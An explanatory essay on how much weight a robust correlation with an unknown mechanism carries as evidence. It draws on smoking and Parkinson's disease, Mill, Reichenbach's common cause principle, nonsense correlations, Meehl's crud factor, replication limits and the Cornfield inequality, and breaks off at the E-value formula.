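# Robust correlations with unknown mechanisms: how much they count as evidence

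## What is a robust correlation, and what does it mean that its mechanism is unknown?

Two quantities are correlated, or associated, when they vary together more than chance would produce, whatever the reason. Some correlations appear in one set of data and vanish in the next. Researchers call a correlation robust when it keeps appearing in new samples or under new methods. A robust correlation can go unexplained for decades or even centuries. Ancient astronomers knew the cycle on which eclipses return long before a theory of planetary motion explained it. In the meantime, people who want to use the correlation have to work out how much they can justifiably conclude from it.

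Smoking and Parkinson's disease are a good example. Parkinson's is a brain disease in which the nerve cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger, gradually die, causing tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Smoking makes almost every common chronic disease more likely, but it apparently makes Parkinson's less likely. Gallo, Vineis and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring causality of the association between smoking and Parkinson’s disease*, analysed 214,533 people in seven European countries, of whom 715 developed Parkinson's. Current smokers developed it at about half the rate of people who had never smoked, with a hazard ratio of 0.49 (the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, comparing people of the same age). For former smokers the ratio was 0.79. The ratio was lower for people who had smoked longer, falling from 0.84 for under 20 years to 0.54 for 30 years or more. Mappin-Kasirer,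 Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*, studied 65 years of records on some 30,000 male British doctors and found that smokers had a 30 to 40% lower risk of dying of Parkinson's.

Nobody knows how smoking could protect against Parkinson's disease. The most common proposal is nicotine, which influences the release of dopamine. Another compound in tobacco slows the breakdown of dopamine and gives mice some protection against a nerve poison. Mappin-Kasirer and colleagues also suggest that smoke may act through the lining of the nose and gut.

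Smoking *causes* the lower rate of Parkinson's among smokers if making some people smoke, and changing nothing else about them, would leave fewer of them with the disease. The *mechanism* is then the set of parts and processes that produce this effect, such as the steps by which a compound in smoke keeps a nerve cell alive. But the lower rate may instead come from a *common cause* (or confounder), a third factor that influences both whether people smoke and whether they fall ill. So "the mechanism is unknown" has two meanings that are easy to confuse but support very different conclusions. It can mean that smoking protects and nobody knows how, or that nobody knows whether smoking protects at all.

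### What can produce a correlation

The first possible explanation is chance, which is the easiest to dismiss here. With 715 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio in current smokers (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) is 0.38 to 0.63, well below the 1.0 that would mean no difference.

The straightforward explanation is that smoking lowers the risk, either by preventing the disease or only by postponing it. If it only postpones the disease, the protective effect might fade over the follow-up. Gallo and colleagues looked for such fading and found none, though they grant that the distinction between preventing and postponing is a bit artificial for a disease of old age.

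The causation could also run from Parkinson's to smoking. The disease affects the brain for years before the first tremor, and people in that early stage may get less out of nicotine and find it easier to quit. Allam, Campbell and colleagues (2005), in *Parkinson’s Disease Protects Against Smoking?*, pooled 26 studies and thought this explanation more probable, because current smokers had a much lower relative risk (0.37) than former smokers (0.84). That gap is weak evidence by itself, because a protective effect that wears off after quitting would also produce it. The timing of the smoking reports is better evidence. The British doctors first reported their smoking an average of 42 years before those with Parkinson's died of it, and the correlation remained when Mappin-Kasirer and colleagues excluded the first ten years of follow-up as a precaution.

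A common cause is harder to rule out. Cautious people may be less likely to smoke and, because of their brain chemistry, more likely to develop Parkinson's. If the early disease itself makes people cautious, this becomes a case of reverse causation, so the two categories are not always distinct. Gallo and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of temperament by studying people who breathed other people's smoke at home or at work, since that exposure depends less on their own character. These people also had a lower rate of Parkinson's, 0.70 times that of unexposed people. The team concluded that this ruled out an unmeasured common cause. That conclusion is too strong, because the confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.99 and widens to include 1.0 when the analysis is limited to never smokers, and passive smoking in childhood was not associated with any difference in the rate.

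The way cases are selected can also create a correlation. Smokers die younger, so a group of elderly Parkinson's patients would include few smokers even if smoking had no effect on the disease. Gallo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people who were alive at the same age, but selection could still produce a correlation. Smokers who reach 75 may be unusually hardy, and whatever makes them hardy might also protect the brain.

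Finally, an error may link the two measurements. Mappin-Kasirer and colleagues counted a case only when the death certificate gave Parkinson's as the underlying cause of death. If a smoker with Parkinson's dies of lung cancer, the certificate names the cancer and the Parkinson's is not counted, so recorded Parkinson's would depend on smoking even if the disease itself did not. They judge this bias to be small because studies that counted living patients agree with theirs. Errors unrelated to the disease usually weaken a correlation instead. For instance, Gallo and colleagues asked about smoking only at recruitment, so some of their "current smokers" had presumably quit long before they were diagnosed.

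Several of these can operate at once. A real but modest protective effect, combined with some early quitting, would look like a large one.

### Robust across what?

The word "robust" is nearly empty until someone adds what the correlation is robust across, and people use it in at least four senses.

The simplest form of robustness is replication in new samples. *Modifiable risk factors associated with the risk of developing Parkinson's disease* reports a meta-analysis of six cohort studies, which follow people over time, starting when they don't have the disease. The pooled risk ratio was 0.47, meaning that current smokers had 0.47 times the risk of people who had never smoked. Gallo and colleagues found a similar ratio.

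A correlation can also be stable when researchers analyze data from the same people in different ways. When Gallo and colleagues kept only the 389 definite or very likely diagnoses, the ratio for current smokers moved from 0.49 to 0.42. When they treated death as an outcome competing with Parkinson's, it was 0.44. Such checks guard against a result that depends on one arbitrary choice by the analyst. But they add no new patients, and they would not reveal a flaw in how the team recruited people or recorded their smoking.

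A correlation may also appear under different methods. Among identical twins, who share their genes, heavier smoking again goes with less Parkinson's. Studies that use inherited variants as a stand-in for smoking likewise find less Parkinson's among people genetically disposed to smoke. Other researchers have used parents' smoking as the stand-in, and found a lower risk in smokers' children even when the children did not smoke. Gallo and colleagues count that in favour of a causal effect, but parental smoking is a good stand-in only if it affects the children's risk through their own smoking, and the children who did not smoke also had a lower risk.

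The last sense of "robust" is that the correlation appears in other populations. The estimate for current smokers was below 1.0 in all seven countries, ranging from 0.24 in Germany to 0.75 in Italy and the UK. Gallo and colleagues tested for differences among the countries and detected none, but the Netherlands supplied only 13 cases, and in four of the seven countries the interval includes 1.0. The data also don't cover populations outside Europe.

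### Mill's two kinds of empirical law

John Stuart Mill devoted a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843) to regularities of this sort, which he called *empirical laws*. Observation or experiment has established an empirical law, but scientists hesitate to rely on it in cases very different from those observed, because they see no reason why it should hold. It presumably follows from more basic laws, but nobody has yet worked out which ones.

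To justify the hesitation, Mill first observes that most regularities depend both on the laws by which causes act and on how the causes happen to be arranged, which Mill calls their "collocation". The planets move in ellipses because of the laws of motion and gravitation, but also because the sun's pull and each planet's original sideways motion happened to stand in a certain proportion. A different proportion would have produced different orbits under the same laws. The laws hold everywhere, but the arrangements follow no rule that Mill could find, so the arrangement in one place is no guide to the arrangement in another. On earth, coal lies only on certain kinds of rock, but it would be rash to expect the same on another planet, where the layers may have formed in a different order.

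When a regularity is unexplained, nobody can tell how much of it depends on laws and how much on arrangement. Its track record is evidence that the right arrangement exists within the range where people have observed the regularity, but not beyond it. Mill therefore limits trust in the regularity to the "time, place, and circumstance" of the observations.

Mill applies this restriction less strictly to unexplained regularities that are known to be causal. For example, a spark turns a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen into water. Chemists of Mill's time could not see the intermediate steps, but nobody doubted that sparking the mixture produced the water. Mill calls the weakness of such laws "trifling" compared with that of regularities not known to be causal, and the restriction applies in full only to the latter. Day has always followed night in human experience, but neither causes the other.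 Both come from the earth's rotation in the light of one sun, and a second sun could end the sequence without changing any law of nature.

Only an explanation or an experiment can move a regularity out of the weaker group. Comparing cases that differ in only one circumstance (Mill's "method of difference") can do this, but looking for what many instances have in common (his "method of agreement") never can, because the common factor may be a side effect of the real cause.

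Lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, is a modern counterpart of Mill's water. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so that the groups differ systematically in nothing else; it is the method of difference applied to people. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* cites a review of such trials in which 36% of patients on lithium relapsed within a year, against 61% on placebo. The drug's official US label, from the FDA, gives its mechanism as a mood stabilizer as "unknown". This is not for want of trying. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, goes through the candidates. The most influential held that lithium works by blocking an enzyme and so starving overactive nerve cells of a substance called inositol. It dominated the field for two decades. Then Belmaker's own laboratory tried another compound that blocks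 the same enzyme, and it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests. Belmaker is no enthusiast, and argues at length that lithium is no better than its rivals, which makes it more telling that Belmaker treats its superiority to placebo as beyond dispute. Whether a drug works and how it works are, for Belmaker, "separate questions". (Philosophers disagree about how separate.)

The correlation between smoking and Parkinson's belongs in the weaker group by Mill's standard, because the evidence is observational, however many times it is repeated. Researchers use twin and genetic comparisons to try to get closer to the method of difference without an experiment.

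Mill's distinction between causal laws and regularities not known to be causal is not absolute. Causal laws also depend on arrangements, as Mill says a few chapters later, because some new factor may always counteract the effect. Lithium's trials, for example, establish that it worked in patients like those enrolled, at the doses given. And a regularity not known to be causal can still be extended a little, to what Mill calls "adjacent" cases. People who had watched the sun rise for five thousand years, with no idea why, could reasonably expect it to rise tomorrow, but not in twenty thousand years' time. In space, the extension is reasonable only where the same individual causes are probably at work. Without knowing the cause, people cannot tell when such a regularity will end. Mill imagines a bedridden person who lives within earshot of Niagara, has never seen it, and supposes that the noise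 will last for ever. Someone who knows that the noise comes from water wearing away a ledge of rock could estimate when it will stop.

### Four uses of a correlation

How much the missing mechanism matters depends on what the correlation is for.

The least demanding use of a correlation is *predicting in the same conditions*. An actuary can forecast how many Swedish smokers will develop Parkinson's next year without knowing how smoking might affect dopamine. The forecast is just as good even if temperament explains the whole correlation. But the correlation must be real rather than a fluke, the sample must resemble the people in the forecast, and whatever produces the pattern must not change.

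*Extrapolating* means using the correlation outside the range or conditions in which it was observed. Here the source of the correlation begins to matter. If temperament is responsible, the correlation should weaken where smoking is so common that cautious people do it too. If early quitting is responsible, it should weaken where hardly anybody quits. If smoke protects nerve cells, it should hold in both places. Conditions can change a lot even within one group. Among the British doctors aged 65 to 69, 67% smoked in 1951 and 8% in 1998. Mappin-Kasirer and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to non-Western populations. Extrapolating requires either some reason to think that the relevant causes are arranged in the same way in the new setting, or a test of the correlation there.

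*Intervening* is changing one quantity in order to change another. This works only if the first quantity causes the second and the intervention changes the part of the cause that produces the effect. *Nicotine Therapy for Parkinson's Disease* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pooled five randomized trials with 346 patients and found no significant benefit from nicotine. Smoking may still protect against the disease, because the estimates were imprecise, nicotine is only one of many ingredients in smoke, and the patients were already ill. By the time of diagnosis, more than half of the dopamine-producing cells in the affected region are typically gone. But the result shows that a correlation can hold up across dozens of studies and still be little help to a doctor deciding what to prescribe. By contrast, doctors can prescribe lithium without a theory of how it works, because trials tested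 the same treatment they now prescribe.

*Explaining* a correlation means saying why it holds, and it is the only use that requires knowing the mechanism, or at least a more basic law. Not knowing the mechanism causes practical problems even when a drug works. Belmaker points out that psychiatrists have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond to lithium, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version of it.

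## What does a correlation that keeps recurring show?

The more often a correlation recurs in new samples, the harder it is to attribute to chance. It seems natural to conclude that some causal connection lies behind it, even if nobody can tell which. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this idea precise in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956.

### Reichenbach's principle

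Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* opens with a passage in which Reichenbach imagines both lamps in a room going out at the same moment. Two bulbs could burn out together by accident, but most people would check the fuse. Reichenbach concludes that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause".

The formal version concerns kinds of event that can happen many times. Two such events, A and B, are positively correlated when

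P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

According to the principle, either one of them then causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. If it is C, then A and B become independent once C is held fixed:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The bar means "given that". The same equation must also hold when C is absent, and C must make both A and B more probable. In Reichenbach's terms, C *screens off* A from B, so someone who already knows whether C happened learns nothing more about B by hearing about A.

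The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers on another of Reichenbach's examples, a touring theatre company whose two leads often fall ill on the same night. They eat together, and on one night in ten the food is bad. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Among the nights with bad food the correlation vanishes, because both are ill on 64% of them, which is 0.8 × 0.8. The principle applies to the long run of nights, not to any single night. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 88%, so on about 12% of those nights the food was fine and they fell ill together by chance.

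The principle is less helpful to a researcher than it may seem. If A and B have two common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation produced by the other, so a correlation that survives adjustment for one suspected common cause may still be due to another. A factor that screens off A from B also need not be a common cause. If smoking protected against Parkinson's disease only by getting nicotine into the brain, holding brain nicotine fixed would remove the correlation, even though nicotine would be a step between smoking and its effect on the disease.

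The principle does not cover every correlation. A dart that lands in one of two largely overlapping regions of a board usually lands in the other too. Neither event causes the other, and there need not be anything about the throw that screens them off. Two questionnaires that both ask about sleep will correlate for much the same reason. In quantum mechanics, measurements on entangled particles appear to violate the principle. The principle is also about real probabilities, so researchers have to exclude chance, selection and linked measurement errors before they can use it.

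### Bread prices and sea levels

The best-known objection comes from Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years of high water tend to be years of expensive bread. Neither causes the other, and it isn't plausible that anything causes both. Each rises for reasons of its own. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces the figures that Sober uses as an illustration:

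| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Each quantity is above its average in half the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in about a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half.

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against so strong a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science, but he dismissed the correlation as "simply sheer nonsense".

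The usual test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the others. But the marriage share fell slowly for decades, so each year's figure was close to the last, and the 46 years contain much less information than 46 independent observations would. Yule showed how badly the test can fail by using two identical waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. Over a short stretch, such as a tenth of a cycle, both waves are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is usually close to +1 or −1.

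Yule expected a nonsense correlation to disappear over a long enough record, which is true for the waves but not for random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the correlation between two independent random walks keeps a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 in the limit of infinite data. When they simulated pairs of walks with 10,000 steps each, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Xie and Zhu (2026) found in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that using only the rank order of the values reduces the spread a little, but the standard tests still become almost certain to report a connection as the walks get longer. At 2,000 steps, one common test counts any rank correlation beyond 0.044 as significant, although the standard deviation for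 unrelated walks is about 0.47. So a longer record of two unrelated, drifting quantities can make the correlation between them look like stronger evidence of a connection.

Kevin Hoover and Daniel Steel both drew on this statistical background in replying to Sober but reached different conclusions, which San Pedro compares. Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the probabilities behind it. When a quantity drifts, the frequencies in a table like the one above do not estimate any fixed probability. The table therefore shows an association but no correlation in Reichenbach's sense, so there is nothing for a common cause to explain. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) similarly distinguishes two particular paths, which may well resemble each other, from the independent processes that generated them.

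Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine and attributes it to mixing. Both quantities are always below average in years 1 to 4 and always above average in years 5 to 8. Once we know which half a year falls in, learning whether one quantity is high or low gives no further information about the other. The correlation appears only when the halves are pooled. Steel therefore counts the example as a real exception to the principle, but one that arises only when the principle is applied to drifting data, where it does not belong.

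In Steel's analysis, the date screens off bread prices from sea levels, as a common cause should. But a date is not a cause, as Yule had already insisted. San Pedro cites a theorem by Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó that a suitable screening-off event can be added to the mathematical description of any correlation. So for such an event to be a common cause, it must also be something that could physically produce both effects.

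Hoover's reply doesn't have to exclude every time series from the principle. If it did, the principle would lose many of its own standard examples. The theatre company is one of them, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, which makes the company a time series too. A narrower exclusion is possible because, according to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025), sample correlations typically settle on the true value when the series are sufficiently stationary (roughly, when their averages and spread stay the same over time) and have a short enough memory. Food poisoning comes closer to meeting these conditions than prices do, because it passes in days, while a rise in prices can last for centuries.

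A simple precaution with drifting series is to correlate their yearly changes instead of their levels. Ernst and colleagues note that the correlation between the steps of two independent random walks shrinks to zero as the walks get longer. In Sober's table, the correlation is 0.99 for levels and 0.47 for yearly changes, and even the 0.47 depends entirely on one year in which both quantities jumped. But looking only at changes can hide a real long-run connection, so economists also test for cointegration, in which some combination of the two series stays stable while each of them drifts.

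Reiss, in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with the defences against Sober and restates the principle as a fallible rule of evidence. This seems about right. If two quantities do not drift and do not overlap by definition, a stable correlation between them is a good reason to suspect a causal connection somewhere, though it does not prove there is one or show which one it is. Sober thinks the true part of the principle concerns likelihood, meaning how probable the data are under each hypothesis. A correlation favours a common cause over separate causes if it would be more probable with a common cause.

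### The crud factor

By that standard, how strongly a correlation supports a hypothesis depends on how often such correlations turn up when the hypothesis is false. In the social sciences, they turn up nearly everywhere. The American psychologist Paul Meehl called this background of correlation the "crud factor". A person's traits depend on many genetic and environmental causes that are themselves correlated, so almost any two traits will be related to some degree.

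Meehl (1990) illustrates this with a questionnaire completed by 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota in 1966. Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, including the father's occupation, birth order, religion, leisure activities and attitude to school. All 105 pairings were statistically significant. When they split up the leisure activities and school clubs to get 45 variables, 92% of the 990 pairings were significant, and the median variable was related to 41 of the other 44. For example, 83% of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutherans. In another data set, with about 25,000 people of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality test. Meehl stresses that these relationships are facts about the world rather than statistical accidents, and that some are easy to explain while others are "completely baffling".

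In a sample that large, a tiny correlation can be significant. Meehl denied that crud correlations are generally tiny, noting that the clinical scales of the same personality test typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40 with one another. Some of that probably comes from the shared method, since people answer every questionnaire with the same habits. Meehl admitted that nobody knew the average size of the crud factor in any field. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* gives a rough idea. Among published correlations that were not statistically significant, the middle 95% had absolute values between 0 and 0.21. Sampling error accounts for part of that range, but psychologists often interpret significant correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, which fall within it.

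Meehl then asked how often a worthless theory would pass a test. Suppose psychologists separately pick a theory and two variables at random, then toss a coin to predict the direction of the correlation. Suppose also that the average correlation in the field is 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, a size Meehl found to be typical. Such a study has a 64% chance of detecting the correlation, and the coin is right half the time, so the theory passes about one test in three, rather than the one in twenty that the significance level suggests. As samples grow, the pass rate approaches one half, so passing a test is weaker evidence for a theory when the study is larger. Meehl had already argued this in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967).

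Orben and Lakens (2020) report in *Crud (Re)Defined* that researchers often cite the crud factor to justify ignoring small but statistically significant effects. Meehl's argument alone doesn't support this, because crud correlations have real causes, however tangled, and even a small correlation may matter. But we should expect such correlations whichever theory is true, so finding one is weak evidence for any particular theory. Meehl also exempts from his argument experiments in which the researcher, rather than the subjects' own histories, determines who gets the treatment.

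### How well do the rival explanations predict it?

Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | rivals)

Suppose a psychologist gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and a true theory would pass the test 80% of the time. If false theories passed only 5% of the time, a success would raise the probability to 64%. If they pass 32% of the time, as in Meehl's example, a success raises it to just 22%. With unlimited data, a true theory always passes and a false one passes half the time, so a success only doubles the odds, raising the probability to 18%.

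A more specific prediction provides much stronger evidence if it is confirmed. If a theory implies a correlation between 0.28 and 0.32, while its rivals allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5 with equal probability, then a result inside the narrow range multiplies the odds in the theory's favor by 25. Few theories in psychology can make such a prediction, which is Meehl's main complaint about them.

The ratio also shows which findings about smoking and Parkinson's disease deserve the most weight. Both explanations predict the lower rate among people who have smoked for longer. If smoking protects like a drug, a larger dose could protect more, and if early quitting explains the correlation, the people who quit have smoked for fewer years. The long gap between the British doctors' smoking reports and their deaths better separates the two explanations, because early quitting would be unlikely to produce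 a lower risk so many years ahead.

The denominator is the hardest part to estimate. It is an average over all the rivals, including those nobody has thought of, weighted by how plausible each one is.

The same formula applies to replications. If the first result was a fluke, a second one like it is improbable, so a few replications are enough to rule out chance. But suppose that temperament produces the correlation between smoking and Parkinson's in every country. Then each new study is just as likely to find the correlation as it would be if smoking protected the brain, so ten more studies would not change the odds between these two explanations.

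### Why replication has a ceiling

A simple model shows how much of a repeated result to credit to a real effect. Let each study's result be the sum of three parts:

result = effect + shared bias + noise

The shared bias is an error common to every study of the same design, such as a confounder that nobody measured. The noise is different each time. Suppose that, before seeing any data, a researcher's uncertainty about each part follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ for the effect, τ for the bias and s for the noise, and that the three are independent. After n studies, the best estimate of the effect is the average result multiplied by

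σ² / (σ² + τ² + s²/n)

This is the effect's share of the total variance. More studies shrink only the noise term, because the noise differs from study to study while the bias stays the same. As n grows, the share approaches σ²/(σ² + τ²) but never exceeds it.

The table uses σ = τ = 0.2 and s = 0.4, so the researcher considers biases and effects equally large on average. It gives the share to credit to the effect when all the studies use one design, and when they are split equally between two designs with independent biases. With two designs, the biases partly cancel, so τ²/2 replaces τ² in the formula.

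| Number of studies | One design | Two designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | – |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Eight studies, four of each design, are worth as much as an infinite number of studies of a single design.

Adding studies of the same design also eventually stops reducing the uncertainty, because the studies share a bias. If unlimited studies of one design averaged 0.30, the best estimate of the effect would be 0.15, with a 95% probability that the effect lies between −0.13 and 0.43. An ordinary meta-analysis that ignores shared bias would report 0.30 with a margin of error close to zero.

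The ceiling depends on how large the biases are compared with the effects. If τ is half of σ, the ceiling for one design is 0.8. If τ is twice σ, it is 0.2. A field with large effects and careful measurement can thus learn a lot from repetition, and a field that hunts for small effects in messy data can learn little. A good randomized trial raises the ceiling by making τ small. (How strong a confounder would have to be to explain a given correlation is a separate calculation.)

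### Is varied evidence better than repeated evidence?

Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. They call this the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. The table supports it, since the second column of shares is higher than the first wherever the two can be compared. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis can fail.

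In a simplified version of their argument, an instrument is either reliable and always gives the right answer, or broken and gives a positive reading at random 20% of the time. Each instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. Two positive readings from separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 71%, while two from the same instrument raise it to 79%.

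Two positives from one instrument are stronger evidence here than one positive from each of two, because agreement between an instrument's readings is also evidence that it is reliable. A broken instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so two positives raise the probability that this instrument is reliable from 10% to 58%. With two instruments, there is only one reading from each to indicate whether it is reliable. In this model, the single instrument gives stronger evidence whenever broken instruments rarely give positives and reliable ones are rare enough.

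The result depends on what "broken" means. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a broken instrument makes a new random choice each time. François Claveau objected in 2013 that an unreliable source is often biased, so it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Suppose that 20% of broken instruments always read positive and the rest always read negative. A second positive from the same instrument then adds no support, because a reliable instrument and a biased one would both give the same reading again. Two positives from one instrument now raise the probability of the hypothesis to only 61%, while positives from two instruments still raise it to 71%, so the thesis holds again. But Claveau also found exceptions. When sources are partly independent, making them slightly more independent sometimes slightly reduces the confirmation they provide. Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes later used a more realistic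 model, in which reliable instruments make occasional random errors and biased ones only lean towards one answer. The thesis still failed in their model, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

For recurring correlations, Claveau's kind of unreliability is more relevant, because an unmeasured common cause does not produce a new, independent error in each study. Where errors are random, as with a laboratory that is sometimes careless, repeating the same test is a sensible way to find out whether to trust it. The replication model leaves out this kind of learning because it treats τ as known. In practice nobody knows how large the biases are, and close agreement between two quite different designs is some evidence that both biases are small.

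The designs have to differ in how they can go wrong. If the biases of the two designs in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.57 instead of 0.67. The seven countries in the European study of smoking and Parkinson's add only limited variety, because in all of them people decided for themselves whether to smoke and when to stop. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other, so they are less independent than they look. Early quitting could still explain the result in twins, but not the result of the genetic studies, because the disease cannot change the genes a person was born with. In the genetic studies, though, a variant might affect the brain by some route other than smoking.

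## Could a hidden common cause explain the correlation?

Repeating a study cannot expose a common cause that affects every repetition, but the size of a correlation limits what such a cause could be. Researchers worked out this limit in the 1950s while arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### The dispute over smoking

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, investigated the rise by interviewing 709 lung cancer patients, most of them in London hospitals, and the same number of patients without cancer, matched by sex and approximate age. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of having smoked were therefore 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer, though this figure depends heavily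 on the count of only two nonsmokers. The smokers with lung cancer also smoked more than the other smokers. Among men, 26% of the smokers with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other smokers.

The interviewers nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because 209 of the people interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease. Those 209 reported smoking about as much as the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations cannot have produced the difference in reported smoking between patients with and without the disease.

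Cohort studies gave similar results. In one, the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men in their fifties and sixties for 44 months. According to *The Case Against the Cigarette*, lung cancer killed 12.8 per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 among those who had, about ten times the rate.

In 1950, Doll and Hill considered a common cause but could not think of one that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and the statistician who had made randomization the basis of experimental design, proposed one. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he dismissed nineteen confirmations of Doll and Hill's result as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". Since nobody could randomly assign teenagers to smoke, two explanations other than smoking causing cancer remained open. The slight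 inflammation that precedes lung cancer might lead people to smoke for comfort, for up to fifteen years before the diagnosis. Fisher thought it more likely that a person's genotype (their inherited genetic makeup) influences both smoking and cancer. He reasoned that inbred strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, so if smokers differ genetically from non-smokers, their cancer rates should differ too.

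Fisher used data on German twins in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) to show that genes influence smoking. Smoking habits were distinctly different in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of fraternal pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on British twins, some of whom had grown up apart. Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 4 had unlike smoking habits, about the same proportion as the 5 out of 26 pairs raised together. This is decent evidence that genes influence smoking, but a common cause would also have to influence lung cancer, and the twin data contained no information about that.

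Fisher's other argument was harder for Doll and Hill to answer. They had asked smokers whether they inhaled, and 62% of those with lung cancer said yes, compared with 67% of the others. If smoke caused the cancer, inhaling it should have raised the risk. Fisher remarked that anyone who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling protects against cancer. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill used all their other patients for comparison and allowed for age and sex, but inhaling still seemed to have no effect on the risk, and they had no good explanation for this.

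### Cornfield's condition

Fisher didn't say how much more common the genotype he proposed as the common cause was among smokers. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues calculated how much more common it would have to be to explain the correlation.

Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a yes-or-no factor, such as carrying a certain gene, explains the whole correlation. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. People without the factor have a risk r of lung cancer. People with it have a risk of g × r, whether or not they smoke. The average risk in each group is then

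smokers: r × (1 + (g − 1)p₁)

non-smokers: r × (1 + (g − 1)p₀)

Dividing the first by the second gives the risk ratio that a study would observe:

RR = (1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator comes from the baseline risk that people run without the factor. This risk is the same for both groups, so it pulls the ratio towards 1. As the factor becomes more dangerous and g grows, the baseline matters less, and the ratio approaches p₁/p₀ but never exceeds it. So if smokers have nine times the risk and smoking has no effect on it, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so at most one non-smoker in nine can have it.

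Suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 20. Smokers would then have 2.6 times the risk of non-smokers. If the gene multiplied the risk by 1,000, they would still have just under 3 times the risk, because the gene is only three times as common among them.

The formula also implies that the factor must multiply the risk at least ninefold, because even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did, the ratio would only be g. Cornfield and colleagues observed that nobody had found or even suggested a factor that came close.

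After the inequality, Fisher's side had to show more than that genes have some influence on smoking, since a modest influence could explain only a modest part of the correlation. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) calls the 1959 paper a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis, but the inequality alone doesn't justify that, because a genotype could be nine times as common among smokers.

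### The E-value

Cornfield's two limits are both too generous to the hidden cause, because a factor can only just meet one of them if its other link is infinitely strong. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined the two. Let the factor be k times as common among smokers and multiply the risk by g. It does most to create a correlation when every smoker has it, so that p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 1/k. Putting these into Cornfield's formula gives the largest risk ratio that the factor could produce by itself:

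B = k × g / (k + g − 1)

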